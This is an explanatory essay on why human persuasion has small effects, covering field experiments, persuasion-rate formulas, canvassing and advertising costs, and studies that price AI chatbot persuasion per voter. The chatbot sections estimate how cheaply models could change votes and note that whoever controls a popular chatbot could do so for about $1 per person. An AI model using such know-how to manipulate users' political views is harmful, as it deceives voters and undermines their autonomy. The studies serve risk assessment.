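# What limits human persuaders, and which of those limits machines can remove

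## How small are the effects of human persuasion, and what could be holding them down?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do by sending them messages. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) review evidence from markets and politics in *Persuasion*. They count only messages from a sender with some potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, and leave out payment and coercion. Advertisements, campaign leaflets, fundraising letters and doorstep conversations all qualify.

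Experiments usually find that attempts to change minds shift few people. In American general elections, the average effect of contacting a voter shortly before polling day is hard to distinguish from zero. Campaigns and companies still spend a great deal on persuasion, and both their critics and their admirers tend to assume that this spending works.

It is less clear why the effects are so small. Part of the reason may be that human persuaders are expensive and get tired, some are bad at the job, and few know enough to answer every objection. Part may be that audiences ignore messages, hold firm opinions, hear the other side and forget. Telling these explanations apart matters in practice now that AI systems can write messages and hold conversations at low cost, because a machine might avoid many of the persuaders' weaknesses but would still face the same audience.

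### Designs and units

The persuasion effect of a message is the difference in opinion or behaviour between people randomly assigned to receive it and people who were not. Random assignment makes two large groups alike, on average, in everything except the message. A campaign cannot learn whether its leaflets work just by comparing people who read them with people who did not, because readers of a Democratic leaflet, for example, probably leaned towards the Democrats already.

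Experiments differ in how free the audience is to ignore the message. In a forced-exposure design, researchers pay or require participants to take in the message, usually in an online survey, and ask for their opinion soon afterwards. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested presidential campaign advertisements this way in 2016. This design measures the message's effect on people who attend to it. In a field experiment, the message arrives in its ordinary setting, through the letterbox or in a social media feed, and people are free to ignore it. The experiment therefore measures the effect on everyone the campaign aims at, many of whom never notice the message. The share who do take it in is called the contact rate.

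Attention explains only part of the gap between the two designs. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that studies of single campaign elements probably overstate the effects of those elements in the field, partly because many take place when voters' party loyalties are not fully activated.

Studies also report effects in different units, which makes their results hard to compare. Some measure the share of people who support a policy. If support rises from 40% to 43%, the effect is three percentage points, a net change of three people in every hundred switching sides. Others ask people how far they agree on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the change in the average answer, in scale points. A rise of three scale points could mean that everybody agreed slightly more and nobody switched sides, or that one person in twenty moved sixty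 points and the rest didn't move, and readers can't tell which from the average alone.

### The persuasion rate

Even a clean difference in percentage points can mislead when the message reached few people, or when most of them already behaved as the persuader wished. DellaVigna and Gentzkow correct for both with the persuasion rate, the share of people reached who changed their behaviour, among those not already behaving that way:

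f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here yT is the share of the treatment group that does the thing in question (votes, buys, donates), and yC is the share of the control group that does it. The terms eT and eC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that received the message, and y0 is the share who would have acted without a message. Researchers can rarely observe y0, so they usually use yC instead.

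A small rise in turnout can reflect a high persuasion rate, which is the share of people a message persuades to vote among those who received it and would not otherwise have voted. Suppose mailers raise turnout by one percentage point, but only 10% of the treatment group received one and 80% would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is then 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. Real rates are lower. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, turnout was 47.2% among people assigned to a doorstep visit and 44.8% among the rest, and canvassers reached 27.9% of their targets, which gives a persuasion rate of 15.6%. The rate for postcards in the same experiment was about 1%.

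The accuracy of the persuasion rate depends on the figure for exposure, which is often unknown. When it is, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everyone received the message, which makes the result a lower bound. In *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, the persuasion rate of blaming language is 0.94% if the whole audience saw it and about 9.45% if a tenth did.

More fundamentally, the econometricians Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee showed in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2023) that the usual formula for persuasion rates generally does not recover the true causal rate and often overstates it. An Italian example in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) shows why. The formula gives a rate of (0.056/0.6) × (1/0.54), or about 17%, for turning voters away from Silvio Berlusconi's coalition. The first fraction covers only people whose exposure the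 natural experiment changed, while the second uses a baseline for everybody near the cut-off, so the product does not describe any group of voters. Persuasion rates are therefore useful only for rough comparison.

### Minimal effects

The idea that campaigns convert few people is old. In *The People's Choice* (1948), Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed voters in an Ohio county through the 1940 presidential campaign and found that it mostly reinforced their existing leanings. Joseph Klapper drew a similar conclusion about mass media in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). Scholars came to call this the minimal-effects view. Critics reasonably replied that two competent campaigns might each move many voters but cancel each other out. By the 2000s, most reviews treated this view as refuted.

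Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, revived the view with better evidence. They gathered 40 field experiments, along with natural experiments of comparable rigour, on mail, phone calls, canvassing, television, online advertisements and leaflets in American elections. Real campaigns had chosen the voters and the messages. Because individuals or areas were assigned contact at random, an opponent could not respond only to people in the treatment group, so a null result here cannot be explained by opposing campaigns cancelling each other out. Where possible, Kalla and Broockman also used estimates for the people the campaign had reached.

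| Setting | Average effect, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The best guess, then, is that late contact in general elections persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic reading of the data is one in 175. Effects appear larger in primaries and ballot measures. Kalla and Broockman attribute this to the missing party label, because a voter choosing between two Democrats or deciding on a tax measure cannot simply follow the party. They describe the primary effect as clear, but its interval includes zero, and it rests on seven estimates that range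 from 0.4 points for automated calls to 42.3 for a candidate knocking on doors. The ballot-measure average is more solid, although twelve of its 23 estimates come from one mail experiment.

The earlier studies of personal contact were few and imprecise, so Kalla and Broockman added nine of their own with Working America, a canvassing organisation, in 2015 and 2016. In the seven randomised studies, the organisation first recruited voters into an online survey with dozens of mostly irrelevant questions, so that respondents would not connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then visited them. Every conversation opened the same way, and the script branched into a persuasive message or a placebo on another subject only once the right person was at the door. The researchers then sent follow-up surveys to the people in both groups who had answered the door. In the other two studies, they tracked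 opinions over several survey waves and compared changes among people whom canvassers had and had not contacted.

The average effect across the randomised estimates from the last two months before the 2016 election was −0.005 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread). In an evenly split two-candidate race, one percentage point equals 0.02 standard deviations, so the effect was about a quarter of a point in the wrong direction, with a standard error of one point. Pooling these studies with the older ones on personal contact gives an average effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

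These canvassing studies are more informative about causes than the mail and television studies. Inattention cannot fully explain the small effects, because a canvasser had spoken to each voter face to face. Saturation does not explain much either, since the vast majority of the voters had received no other persuasive visit. Lack of skill is also an unlikely explanation, because the same organisation had larger effects in other elections. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, it raised support for its candidate by about 11 points a week after the visit, though anything from 3 to 20 points would fit the data. In a special election for the Washington state legislature, it raised support by about six points. The main differences between the Philadelphia primary and the 2016 general election were the choice voters faced and what they had already heard about it.

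### When general-election persuasion does work

Kalla and Broockman found two rare circumstances in which general-election voters moved, one of which is early contact. Canvassing in late August 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about six points, but the effect had disappeared by election day, and the same programme had no immediate effect when canvassers repeated it closer to the vote. Their explanation is that an early message reaches voters before competing ones do. By the autumn, they argue, voters have learned most of what they care to know from news coverage and the opposing campaign, and otherwise rely on party loyalty.

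The other circumstance is when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and a campaign works unusually hard to find the voters who object to it. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position, then told them by letter that the Republican senator did not. The letters moved the vote by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left flyers attacking the governor over a law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. An experiment showed that black voters responded well and white voters badly. The organisation had not expected this, and it dropped many white voters from its lists.

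How much such targeting helps is uncertain. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), a summary for practitioners by the same researchers, credits one targeted Senate programme with 9.3 votes per 100 conversations. But their article's pooled estimate for the late, retargeted canvassing is only about one percentage point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers warn that the exceptions close to election day may be flukes.

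Kalla and Broockman point out that their average of zero covers only what campaigns have tried, so larger effects may still be possible. Their evidence also mostly covered the effect of one extra contact at a time, so many tiny effects could still add up, and it included little on television or digital advertising.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) partly filled both gaps in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*. For six weeks before that election, they removed all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users, in samples of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users whose feeds were unchanged saw an average of 23 such advertisements a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates, and the data rule out an effect on favourability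 towards Donald Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations. This is strong evidence about the online campaign as parties ran it, but weaker evidence about what online persuasion could do, because parties showed their advertisements mainly to their own supporters, and only 26% of the presidential ones aimed to persuade, while a larger share asked for money.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects than ordinary campaign outreach achieves. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded video creators from August to December 2024. Views shifted among the participants who were offered $20 for each of nine quizzes on the creators' output. They watched about 11 to 15 videos per creator, and their views moved by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Part of this effect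 arose because a comparison group following non-political creators drifted to the right. Even so, the treated group also directed more of its donations to liberal causes than people who had followed no assigned creators. The experiment shows that views could still be changed during a polarised presidential campaign. But the researchers had paid for months of attention and found the largest effects among participants who had come to trust the creators, and few campaigns can secure that attention or trust.

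### A chain of factors

All of these findings fit into one piece of arithmetic. The number of people a campaign has moved by the day that counts is:

people targeted × contact rate × effect per contact × share retained, less what opponents undo

In a hypothetical example, a campaign targets 100,000 people and its message reaches 20% of them, or 20,000. With an effect of three percentage points per contact, it persuades 600 people. If a quarter of the effect survives until election day, 150 remain persuaded. A persuader four times as effective would persuade 12 in every 100 people, but might reach only 2% of the list, perhaps because people have to agree to a long conversation. It would then persuade 240 of 2,000 people, and 60 would remain persuaded on election day. It would have to reach 5% of the list to match the weaker message.

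Each study design measures a different part of this chain. An experiment that forces exposure and asks for opinions immediately fixes the contact rate and the share retained at 100%. Applied to the first campaign, it would give an effect of three points, while the campaign as a whole gained 0.15% of its list, and both figures would be correct. Kalla and Broockman's canvassing studies also exclude the contact rate, because they compare only people who answered the door. The zero effect they found must therefore arise later in the chain. Late contact had little effect even at first, and the effects of early contact did not last.

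The final term is the hardest to observe. An experiment on individuals holds the opponents' activity roughly constant for both groups, which keeps the comparison clean but can't show how opponents would respond to a full campaign. The factors also depend on one another. If a campaign sends many more messages, people may learn to stop opening them, so increasing the first factor can reduce the second.

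### Whose limits are they?

Druckman's framework, meant to unify research on persuasion, separates speakers and receivers from the message, the outcome and the setting. To ask what a better persuader could change, it is enough to separate persuader-side limits, which belong to whoever does the persuading, from audience-side limits, which belong to the people addressed. Opposing messages are strictly part of the setting, but they fit better among the audience-side limits because a persuader cannot get rid of them by becoming more skilled.

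| Limit | Side | Factor it mainly reduces | A way to lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per contact | Persuader | People targeted | More money, cheaper channels |
| Fatigue | Persuader | People targeted, effect per contact | More staff, a machine |
| Uneven skill | Persuader | Effect per contact | Training, selection |
| Thin knowledge | Persuader | Effect per contact | Briefing, a machine |
| Slow learning | Persuader | Effect per contact | Experiments during the campaign |
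| Poor tailoring | Persuader | Effect per contact | Data about the person |
| Inattention | Audience | Contact rate | Paying people to attend |
| Firm opinions | Audience | Effect per contact | Less familiar subjects |
| Opposing messages | Audience | Effect per contact, net result | Early or uncontested settings |
| Forgetting | Audience | Share retained | Repetition |
| Adaptation to cheap channels | Audience | Contact rate | A new channel |

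Researchers can test which of these limits matter by removing one, leaving the others in place as far as possible, and measuring any increase in effects. Chmel and colleagues came close to this for inattention by paying participants for their attention, but those participants also got months of repetition and a familiar face.

An effect that doesn't grow is harder to interpret, because a tight limit can hide a looser one. In the invented example, doubling the effect of the persuader who reaches 2% of the list would add 60 people in 100,000, or 0.06 of a percentage point. Kalla and Broockman's pooled estimate for late contact, built from 29 separate results, has a margin of error of about 0.4 points. No ordinary field experiment would detect the improvement, but a forced-exposure study of the same persuader would measure an increase from 12 points to 24.

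## What does it cost to change one mind, and how much cheaper is a machine?

Cost is the limit on human persuaders that machines seem most likely to remove. A canvasser earns a wage for every hour spent walking between houses, whereas a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once for a few cents each. But much of what campaigns pay for each contact goes on finding someone willing to listen, and campaigns that use chatbots still have to find those people.

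### What a human contact costs

Most published cost figures come from research on turnout, because official records show who voted. In 2004 the political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber estimated that door-to-door canvassing costs about $19 per extra vote. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cost of Door-to-Door Canvassing is $19 Per Vote, Research Finds* (2004) explains the calculation. A canvasser who earns $16 an hour and speaks to 12 people an hour costs $1.33 per conversation, and it takes 14 conversations to produce one extra vote. By 2016 Green and Gerber's estimate had reached $31, according to the radio news programme The World (2016).

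Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, re-analysed 240 of the experiments behind such estimates. They found smaller effects in national elections, when turnout is already high and many other groups are contacting the same voters.

| Method | Cost per extra vote, 2004 | Cost per extra vote, 2016 | Effect on turnout in minor elections, points | Effect in national elections, points |
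|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | $19 | $31 | 4.58 | 3.05 |
| Paid phone calls | $35–$200 (all live calls) | $58–$125 | 1.66 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary mail | $59–$200 | $91–$137 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Leaflets | $43 | $47 | – | – |

The effects of canvassing and calls are measured per person reached, while those of mail are measured per person on the mailing list. At the 2004 wage, the smaller effect in national elections would raise the cost of gaining one vote by canvassing from $19 to about $44.

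Twelve conversations an hour also looks optimistic. J-PAL's *Getting Out the Vote in Local Elections in the United States*, a summary of trials in six cities in 2001, reports that canvassers reached between 14% and 45% of households. At the others, nobody was home, the address was wrong or the person refused to talk. Turnout rose by 7.1 points among the people canvassers reached, but by only 2.1 points among everyone on their lists. At a contact rate of 30%, a canvasser would have to try 40 doors an hour to hold 12 conversations.

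Evidence from deep canvassing, in which canvassers and voters exchange personal stories without judgement, suggests that canvassers can spend far longer finding people than talking to them. *Deep Canvassing Primer*, a 2016 guide for campaigners by Fleischer, Keating and colleagues, puts the average deep canvass at ten minutes and the usual conventional one at under 30 seconds. Yet one deep-canvassing programme made only 25% fewer contacts than conventional canvassing. If conversations in that comparison were of typical length, a conventional canvasser would have spent about 28 minutes finding each person and half a minute talking. That is roughly two contacts an hour, so at $16 an hour each contact would cost nearly $8.

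Campaigns save on wages by using volunteers but still have to manage them. Fleischer and colleagues advise campaigns to start months ahead and to hire organisers who ideally only recruit, train and develop canvassers. Green and Gerber (2019) write in the introduction to their handbook *Get Out the Vote* that more personal contact is harder to reproduce on a large scale, and this need for management is one reason.

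### From a contact to a changed mind

The cost of a contact matters less than the cost of a result. For persuasion, the calculation is:

cost per person persuaded = cost per completed contact ÷ effect per contact ÷ retained share

Fleischer and colleagues illustrate the first division with invented but plausible numbers for turnout. A mailing that costs $2 per voter and raises turnout by 0.5 points costs $400 per vote. A deep canvass that costs $10 per contact and raises turnout by five points costs $200 per vote. If only half of that effect lasted until election day, the deep canvass would also cost $400 per vote.

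Very cheap contact can therefore be a bad purchase. Automated calls and mass emails had no detectable effect on turnout in the 2004 estimates, so their low price per contact did not mean a low cost per vote. In an interview with Columbia Magazine, Green called the belief that cheap contact is a bargain "the buyer's illusion".

Changing a vote is usually harder than getting a supporter to the polls, but it is worth more because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. Kalla and Broockman's pooled estimate for the effect of personal contact late in a general election was 0.58 percentage points. That implies a cost of about $230 per person persuaded at $1.33 per conversation, and nearly $1,400 at $8. The true cost could be far higher, since their data are consistent with no effect. In the Philadelphia primary, canvassing moved support by about 11 points, which implies $12 per person persuaded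 at the lower contact cost and $73 at the higher one. Persuading someone was therefore about nineteen times more expensive in the general election than in the primary, a bigger difference than most savings on labour could make.

### A chatbot against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made this calculation for a machine in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Their first experiment, in December 2024, had 5,198 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some had a text conversation with Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Its instructions were based on training materials for canvassers. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, and a placebo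 group watched a video on another subject.

The chatbot raised support for the policy by 15.5 percentage points, and the video raised it by 15.7. Five weeks later, the effects were 6.9 and 7.0 points.

The second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, because few last three minutes. It had 5,267 participants, used a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and covered immigration, transgender people's use of bathrooms, and the minimum wage. Across the three subjects, the average effects of the chatbot and the advertisements differed by about a tenth of a percentage point. On transgender rights, the advertisement had a larger effect (9.8 points) than the chatbot (6.0 points). The chatbot had no advantage per minute of attention, since participants could spend more than eight minutes with it.

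Both experiments forced exposure. Chen and colleagues therefore went on to estimate what a campaign would pay to obtain that exposure.

For advertisements, they used a price from campaign practitioners of $50 per thousand showings on YouTube, or 5 cents each. They took the lasting effect in the survey to be five percentage points, close to the average over the three immigration questions. They then assumed that only 1% of this effect would survive in ordinary viewing. At that rate, one person is persuaded for every 2,000 showings, which cost $100.

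They tried to recruit people for the chatbot with advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited users to talk to an AI, first without payment and then with a $1 gift card. They also calculated the cost of using Prolific. Here they assumed that the full five points would remain.

| Way of finding people | Recruitment spending | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
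| Meta advertisement, no payment | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 gift card | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | – | – | $2.39 | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version of the study gives almost the same range, $48 to $75.

### Computing is the small part

Computing costs about 5 cents per conversation, or around 2% of the total. With a lasting effect of five percentage points, computing costs $1 per person persuaded. Finding people willing to talk costs the other $47 to $73, so a free model would barely reduce the total cost.

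Paying people did not solve the problem either. In 59% of the chats that the gift-card advertisement produced, the person never replied to the chatbot's greeting. Only 73 people typed two or more messages. Counting only those 73 raises the cost per person persuaded from $53 to about $73.

These 73 people were 0.9% of the 8,253 who saw the advertisement. Chen and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would yield 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific is cheaper per conversation but has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people, but its assumed effect is so small that it would gain only 21,000 votes.

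Estimates that count only computing are much lower. An article in MIT Technology Review in December 2025 put the cost of AI conversations with every registered voter in the United States at under $1 million, or less than a cent for each of about 174 million voters. Even at 5 cents each, the total would be only about $9 million. But at Prolific's $2.39 each, the same number of conversations would cost over $400 million, and none of the three recruitment methods could supply that many people. If voters responded at the rate Meta's users did, about 1.5 million would talk. The $1 million figure is a reasonable estimate of the cost of generating the AI's side of the conversations, but it is little help in estimating the cost of changing votes.

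### Is the chatbot really cheaper?

The $100 figure for advertisements is the weakest in the comparison. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of the video's survey effect would remain in a real YouTube campaign. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest, arguing that real campaigns have minimal effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the median answer, an advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded. It would cost less than the cheapest chatbot if slightly more than 2% of the survey effect remained.

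A very low figure for advertisements could be right, since Allcott and colleagues detected no effect of political advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. But the chatbot's effect was also measured in a survey, and the calculation doesn't reduce it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than those from Prolific. If conversations with Meta users had half the effect, the unpaid method would cost about $147 per person persuaded rather than $74. The study is good evidence that recruitment makes up most of a chatbot's cost, but it doesn't establish whether chatbots or advertisements are cheaper.

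Machines have a clearer cost advantage over canvassers than over advertisements, because a deep canvass needs a person for every conversation, while an advertisement can be replayed without further labour. If a $10 canvass and a $2.39 chat both had a lasting effect of five points, they would cost $200 and $48 per person persuaded. But canvassers are much better at getting people to have the conversation. Fleischer and colleagues report that in one Los Angeles programme, over 70% of voters who opened the door completed the full conversation. A campaign that needs particular voters in a particular district may be able to reach them only by canvassing, even though it is more expensive.

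### Do better models change the price?

The 2025 cost estimates are based on the effect of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 participants. In the first of two experiments, four models raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. They also shifted opinion against a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. The survey failed to display the minimum-wage advertisement, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting their earlier result to fit the new sample.

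Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their own earlier data give reason to doubt this. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already moved opinion by 20.3 points on immigration and 12.5 on the minimum wage, and the chatbots' effects have barely changed since. The measured effect of the advertisements fell, from 19.1 points to 13.5 on immigration and from 9.7 to 5.9 on the minimum wage. Differences between the samples or in the chatbots' instructions may have hidden some improvement. But the cost of changing a mind with a chatbot depends on the chatbot's own effect, so a weaker advertisement does not lower it.

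The second experiment, in November 2025, tested four models on people who disagreed with the position the chatbot was defending. It measured only immediate effects, so a new cost estimate has to borrow a retained share from elsewhere. In the 2025 study, about 45% of the chatbot's effect on the tuition question remained after five weeks. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, an account of other chatbot experiments, gives about a third after a month. With Prolific's $2.39 per conversation, the results are:

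| Model | Immediate effect, points | Cost per person persuaded if a third lasts | Cost if 45% lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | $38 | $28 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | $46 | $34 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | $49 | $36 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | $61 | $45 |

The strongest model therefore lowers the original $48 to between $28 and $38, while the weakest may not lower it at all. Recruiting through unpaid Meta advertisements would raise every figure by about half. The newer chatbots wrote a median of 757 words per conversation, compared with 258 in the first 2025 experiment, but tripling the computing cost would add only ten cents.

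Anyone who controlled a chatbot that people already use would avoid most recruitment costs. Six of the best-known services had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, and Chen, Kalla and Le warn that malicious actors who gained control of such systems could exploit people's reliance on them. Based on the 2025 figures, the remaining cost would be about $1 of computing per person persuaded. This assumes that people who opened the app for another purpose would tolerate a political conversation and be persuaded by it as much as paid participants were.

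## Does spending more money buy more persuasion?

A large company or a presidential campaign can already afford to reach most Americans repeatedly, but its returns are small, and the last dollars it spends seem to achieve the least. If cost were the main limit on persuasion, these persuaders would have large effects, and the effects would keep growing as they spent more.

### What doubling a budget does to sales

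Economists describe the return to advertising with an elasticity. Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch, in *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (2011), define the short-term version as the percentage change in a brand's current sales when its current advertising changes by 1%. A long-term elasticity also counts the later sales that the same advertising brings in. If the elasticity is constant, then:

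sales = k × advertising^β

Here β is the elasticity and k is a constant for the brand. At an elasticity of 0.1, doubling advertising raises sales by about 7% (2^0.1 ≈ 1.072), and ten times as much advertising raises them by 26%.

Elasticity can be low even when extra advertising works as well as the first advertisements did. Most people who buy a familiar brand of soup would buy it without advertising. Suppose advertising brings in two of the brand's 100 sales, and twice as much advertising would bring in four. Doubling the advertising would double its effect but raise total sales by only 2%, from 100 to 102.

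The elasticity also determines how much advertising is worth buying. Suppose a company makes 30 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. Another dollar of advertising then pays for itself only while the advertising budget, as a share of revenue, is below 0.3 times the elasticity. That limit is 3% at an elasticity of 0.1, but only about 0.4% at 0.014.

### Why early estimates were too high

Sethuraman and colleagues pooled 872 short-term estimates of advertising elasticity from studies published between 1960 and 2008 and found an average of 0.12. *Brand Marketing*, a chapter of an online marketing text, gives their long-term average as 0.24, which implies that permanently doubling advertising would raise sales by 18%. Both averages are probably several times too high.

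One reason is publication bias. Researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results, and a small, noisy study reaches significance only when its estimate happens to be large. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, looked for this pattern in 538 elasticities. The core of their method is to fit a line:

reported elasticity = b0 + b1 × standard error

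If researchers reported everything they found, noisy and precise studies would give the same average, and b1 would be zero. If noisy studies report larger effects, b1 is positive, and b0 estimates the effect a perfectly precise study would find. After corrections for this and other distortions, the average was less than a fifth of what earlier reviews found, at 0.0008 in the short term and 0.03 in the long term. The method could overcorrect if small studies covered products that respond more to advertising, although Korkames and colleagues checked their result with several other techniques.

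The other reason is that companies aim advertising at people who are already likely to buy. A sunscreen maker that advertises in June will see sales rise along with its advertising, even if nobody pays attention to the ads.

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested the effect of search advertising by switching it off at the online marketplace eBay. The clearest case was advertisements shown to people who searched for eBay by name. When eBay stopped buying them on Microsoft's search engine, MSN, clicks from MSN fell by 5.6%, according to a supplement to the study. Some of that fall was seasonal, so the researchers used clicks from Google, where eBay was still advertising, as a comparison, and concluded that the advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit. People who typed "eBay" were already looking for the site and could click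 the free link instead.

Advertisements on other search terms did influence new and infrequent customers. But most of the money was spent on reaching frequent customers, whose purchases did not change, and the average return was negative. Conventional estimates of the return had been far higher because they attributed the purchases of everyone who clicked to advertising.

### Television advertising for 288 brands

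Search advertising is an extreme case because people reveal what they want before they see an advertisement. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) studied television advertising for 288 established brands of ordinary consumer goods, using weekly sales in 12,671 American shops from 2010 to 2014.

Shapiro and colleagues had no experiment, so they relied on chance differences in when and where advertisements ran. Advertisers buy as much as 80% of airtime well in advance, often in bulk through agencies, and stations sell leftover slots in bundles, so nobody fully plans the exact week and city in which an advertisement runs. The researchers compared sales in the same shop at times of heavier and lighter advertising, after allowing for the season and national trends. As a check, they compared neighbouring counties on either side of a boundary between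 television markets and got nearly the same results.

The median elasticity was 0.030 with no allowance for targeting. Allowing for differences between shops and seasons cut it to 0.015, and the final estimate was 0.014. Predictable targeting by place and season had therefore doubled the apparent effect of advertising for the typical brand. The mean was 0.023, and two thirds of the individual estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

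| Evidence | Elasticity | Sales gain from doubling advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Sethuraman and colleagues, short-term average | 0.12 | 8.7% |
| Sethuraman and colleagues, long-term average | 0.24 | 18% |
| Korkames and colleagues, long-term average after corrections | 0.03 | 2.1% |
| Shapiro and colleagues, long-term mean | 0.023 | 1.6% |
| Shapiro and colleagues, long-term median | 0.014 | 1.0% |

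At these elasticities, most of the brands lost money on their advertising. The median brand spent 2.8% of its revenue on television. If it made 30 cents of profit per dollar of sales, an extra dollar of advertising would have earned back about 0.3 × 0.014/0.028, or 15 cents. The researchers calculated this more carefully for each brand and found a median of 12 cents for a typical week's advertising. Compared with no advertising, the full schedule earned back 43 cents per dollar. The difference reflects diminishing returns, which the researchers' formula partly assumes. About a third of brands made a profit on their full schedule.

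Some advertising may still be profitable. New products may benefit more than established ones, and for 58% of brands the data did not show whether the full advertising schedule made or lost money. Lewis and Rao showed in 2015 that such returns are hard to measure even with very large experiments, which helps explain why companies keep advertising. Shapiro and colleagues add that managers may fear that evidence of unprofitable campaigns would hurt their careers.

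An older set of experiments, which randomised television advertisements across households in the 1980s, gave an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products. Shapiro and colleagues think television advertising may have become less effective since then, while Korkames and colleagues conclude that advertising as a whole has become more effective, with the highest elasticities online. Even an elasticity of 0.05 is less than half the short-term average in the older review, and it implies that doubling the budget would raise sales by only 3.5%.

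### Campaign spending

Advertising should have a better chance of making a difference in elections, where a small shift in votes can change who governs. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) applied the boundary method to the presidential campaigns of 2004, 2008 and 2012, comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets. Such counties may have similar voters but receive very different numbers of advertisements. The total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout. But when one side's advantage in advertising grew by one standard deviation, its lead in the vote grew by about half a percentage point. One voter in 400 switching sides would produce that change, which could decide a very close state but not most others.

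*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) extended this work to elections from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president down to state treasurer. Advertising had much larger effects in the less prominent contests. Voters know little about candidates for state treasurer, so an advertisement may be most of what they hear about them. This agrees with Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaign contact has a larger effect where voters have less information.

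Spenkuch and Toniatti attribute advertising's effect mainly to changes in who turns out, while Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw find that advertising mainly changes how people vote. If Spenkuch and Toniatti are right, even the half-point effect mostly doesn't come from persuading people to change their opinions.

Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) tested online spending directly in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*. In 2020 an $8.9 million programme ran social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden for eight months. The experiment covered about two million voters in five closely fought states who were judged persuadable and not very attentive to politics. The programme excluded a randomly chosen control group.

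Average turnout did not change detectably. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people a statistical model classed as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump, a difference that was only just statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size and everyone voted as the model predicted, Biden's lead grew by about 0.35 votes per 100 people treated. At over $4 a person, each vote added to the lead cost well over $1,000, compared with Green and Gerber's estimate of $31 per extra vote from canvassing. However, public records show only whether people voted, so the experiment could not detect anyone who switched from Trump to Biden.

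Allcott and colleagues did measure opinions in their Facebook and Instagram experiment, and detected no change. But their users had seen months of advertising before the experiment began, so the result is better evidence of the effect of additional advertisements than of the first ones.

### When both sides spend the same

A campaign can have good reason to spend heavily even if total spending has no effect on the result. Suppose a campaign's first $50 million wins it one percentage point of the vote, and its next $50 million wins another 0.4 points. If both sides spend $50 million, or both spend $100 million, the gains cancel out and the result is the same. But if one side spends $100 million and the other spends nothing, the side that spends nothing loses 1.4 points. Neither side can safely stop, although both would be better off if they could agree to spend less.

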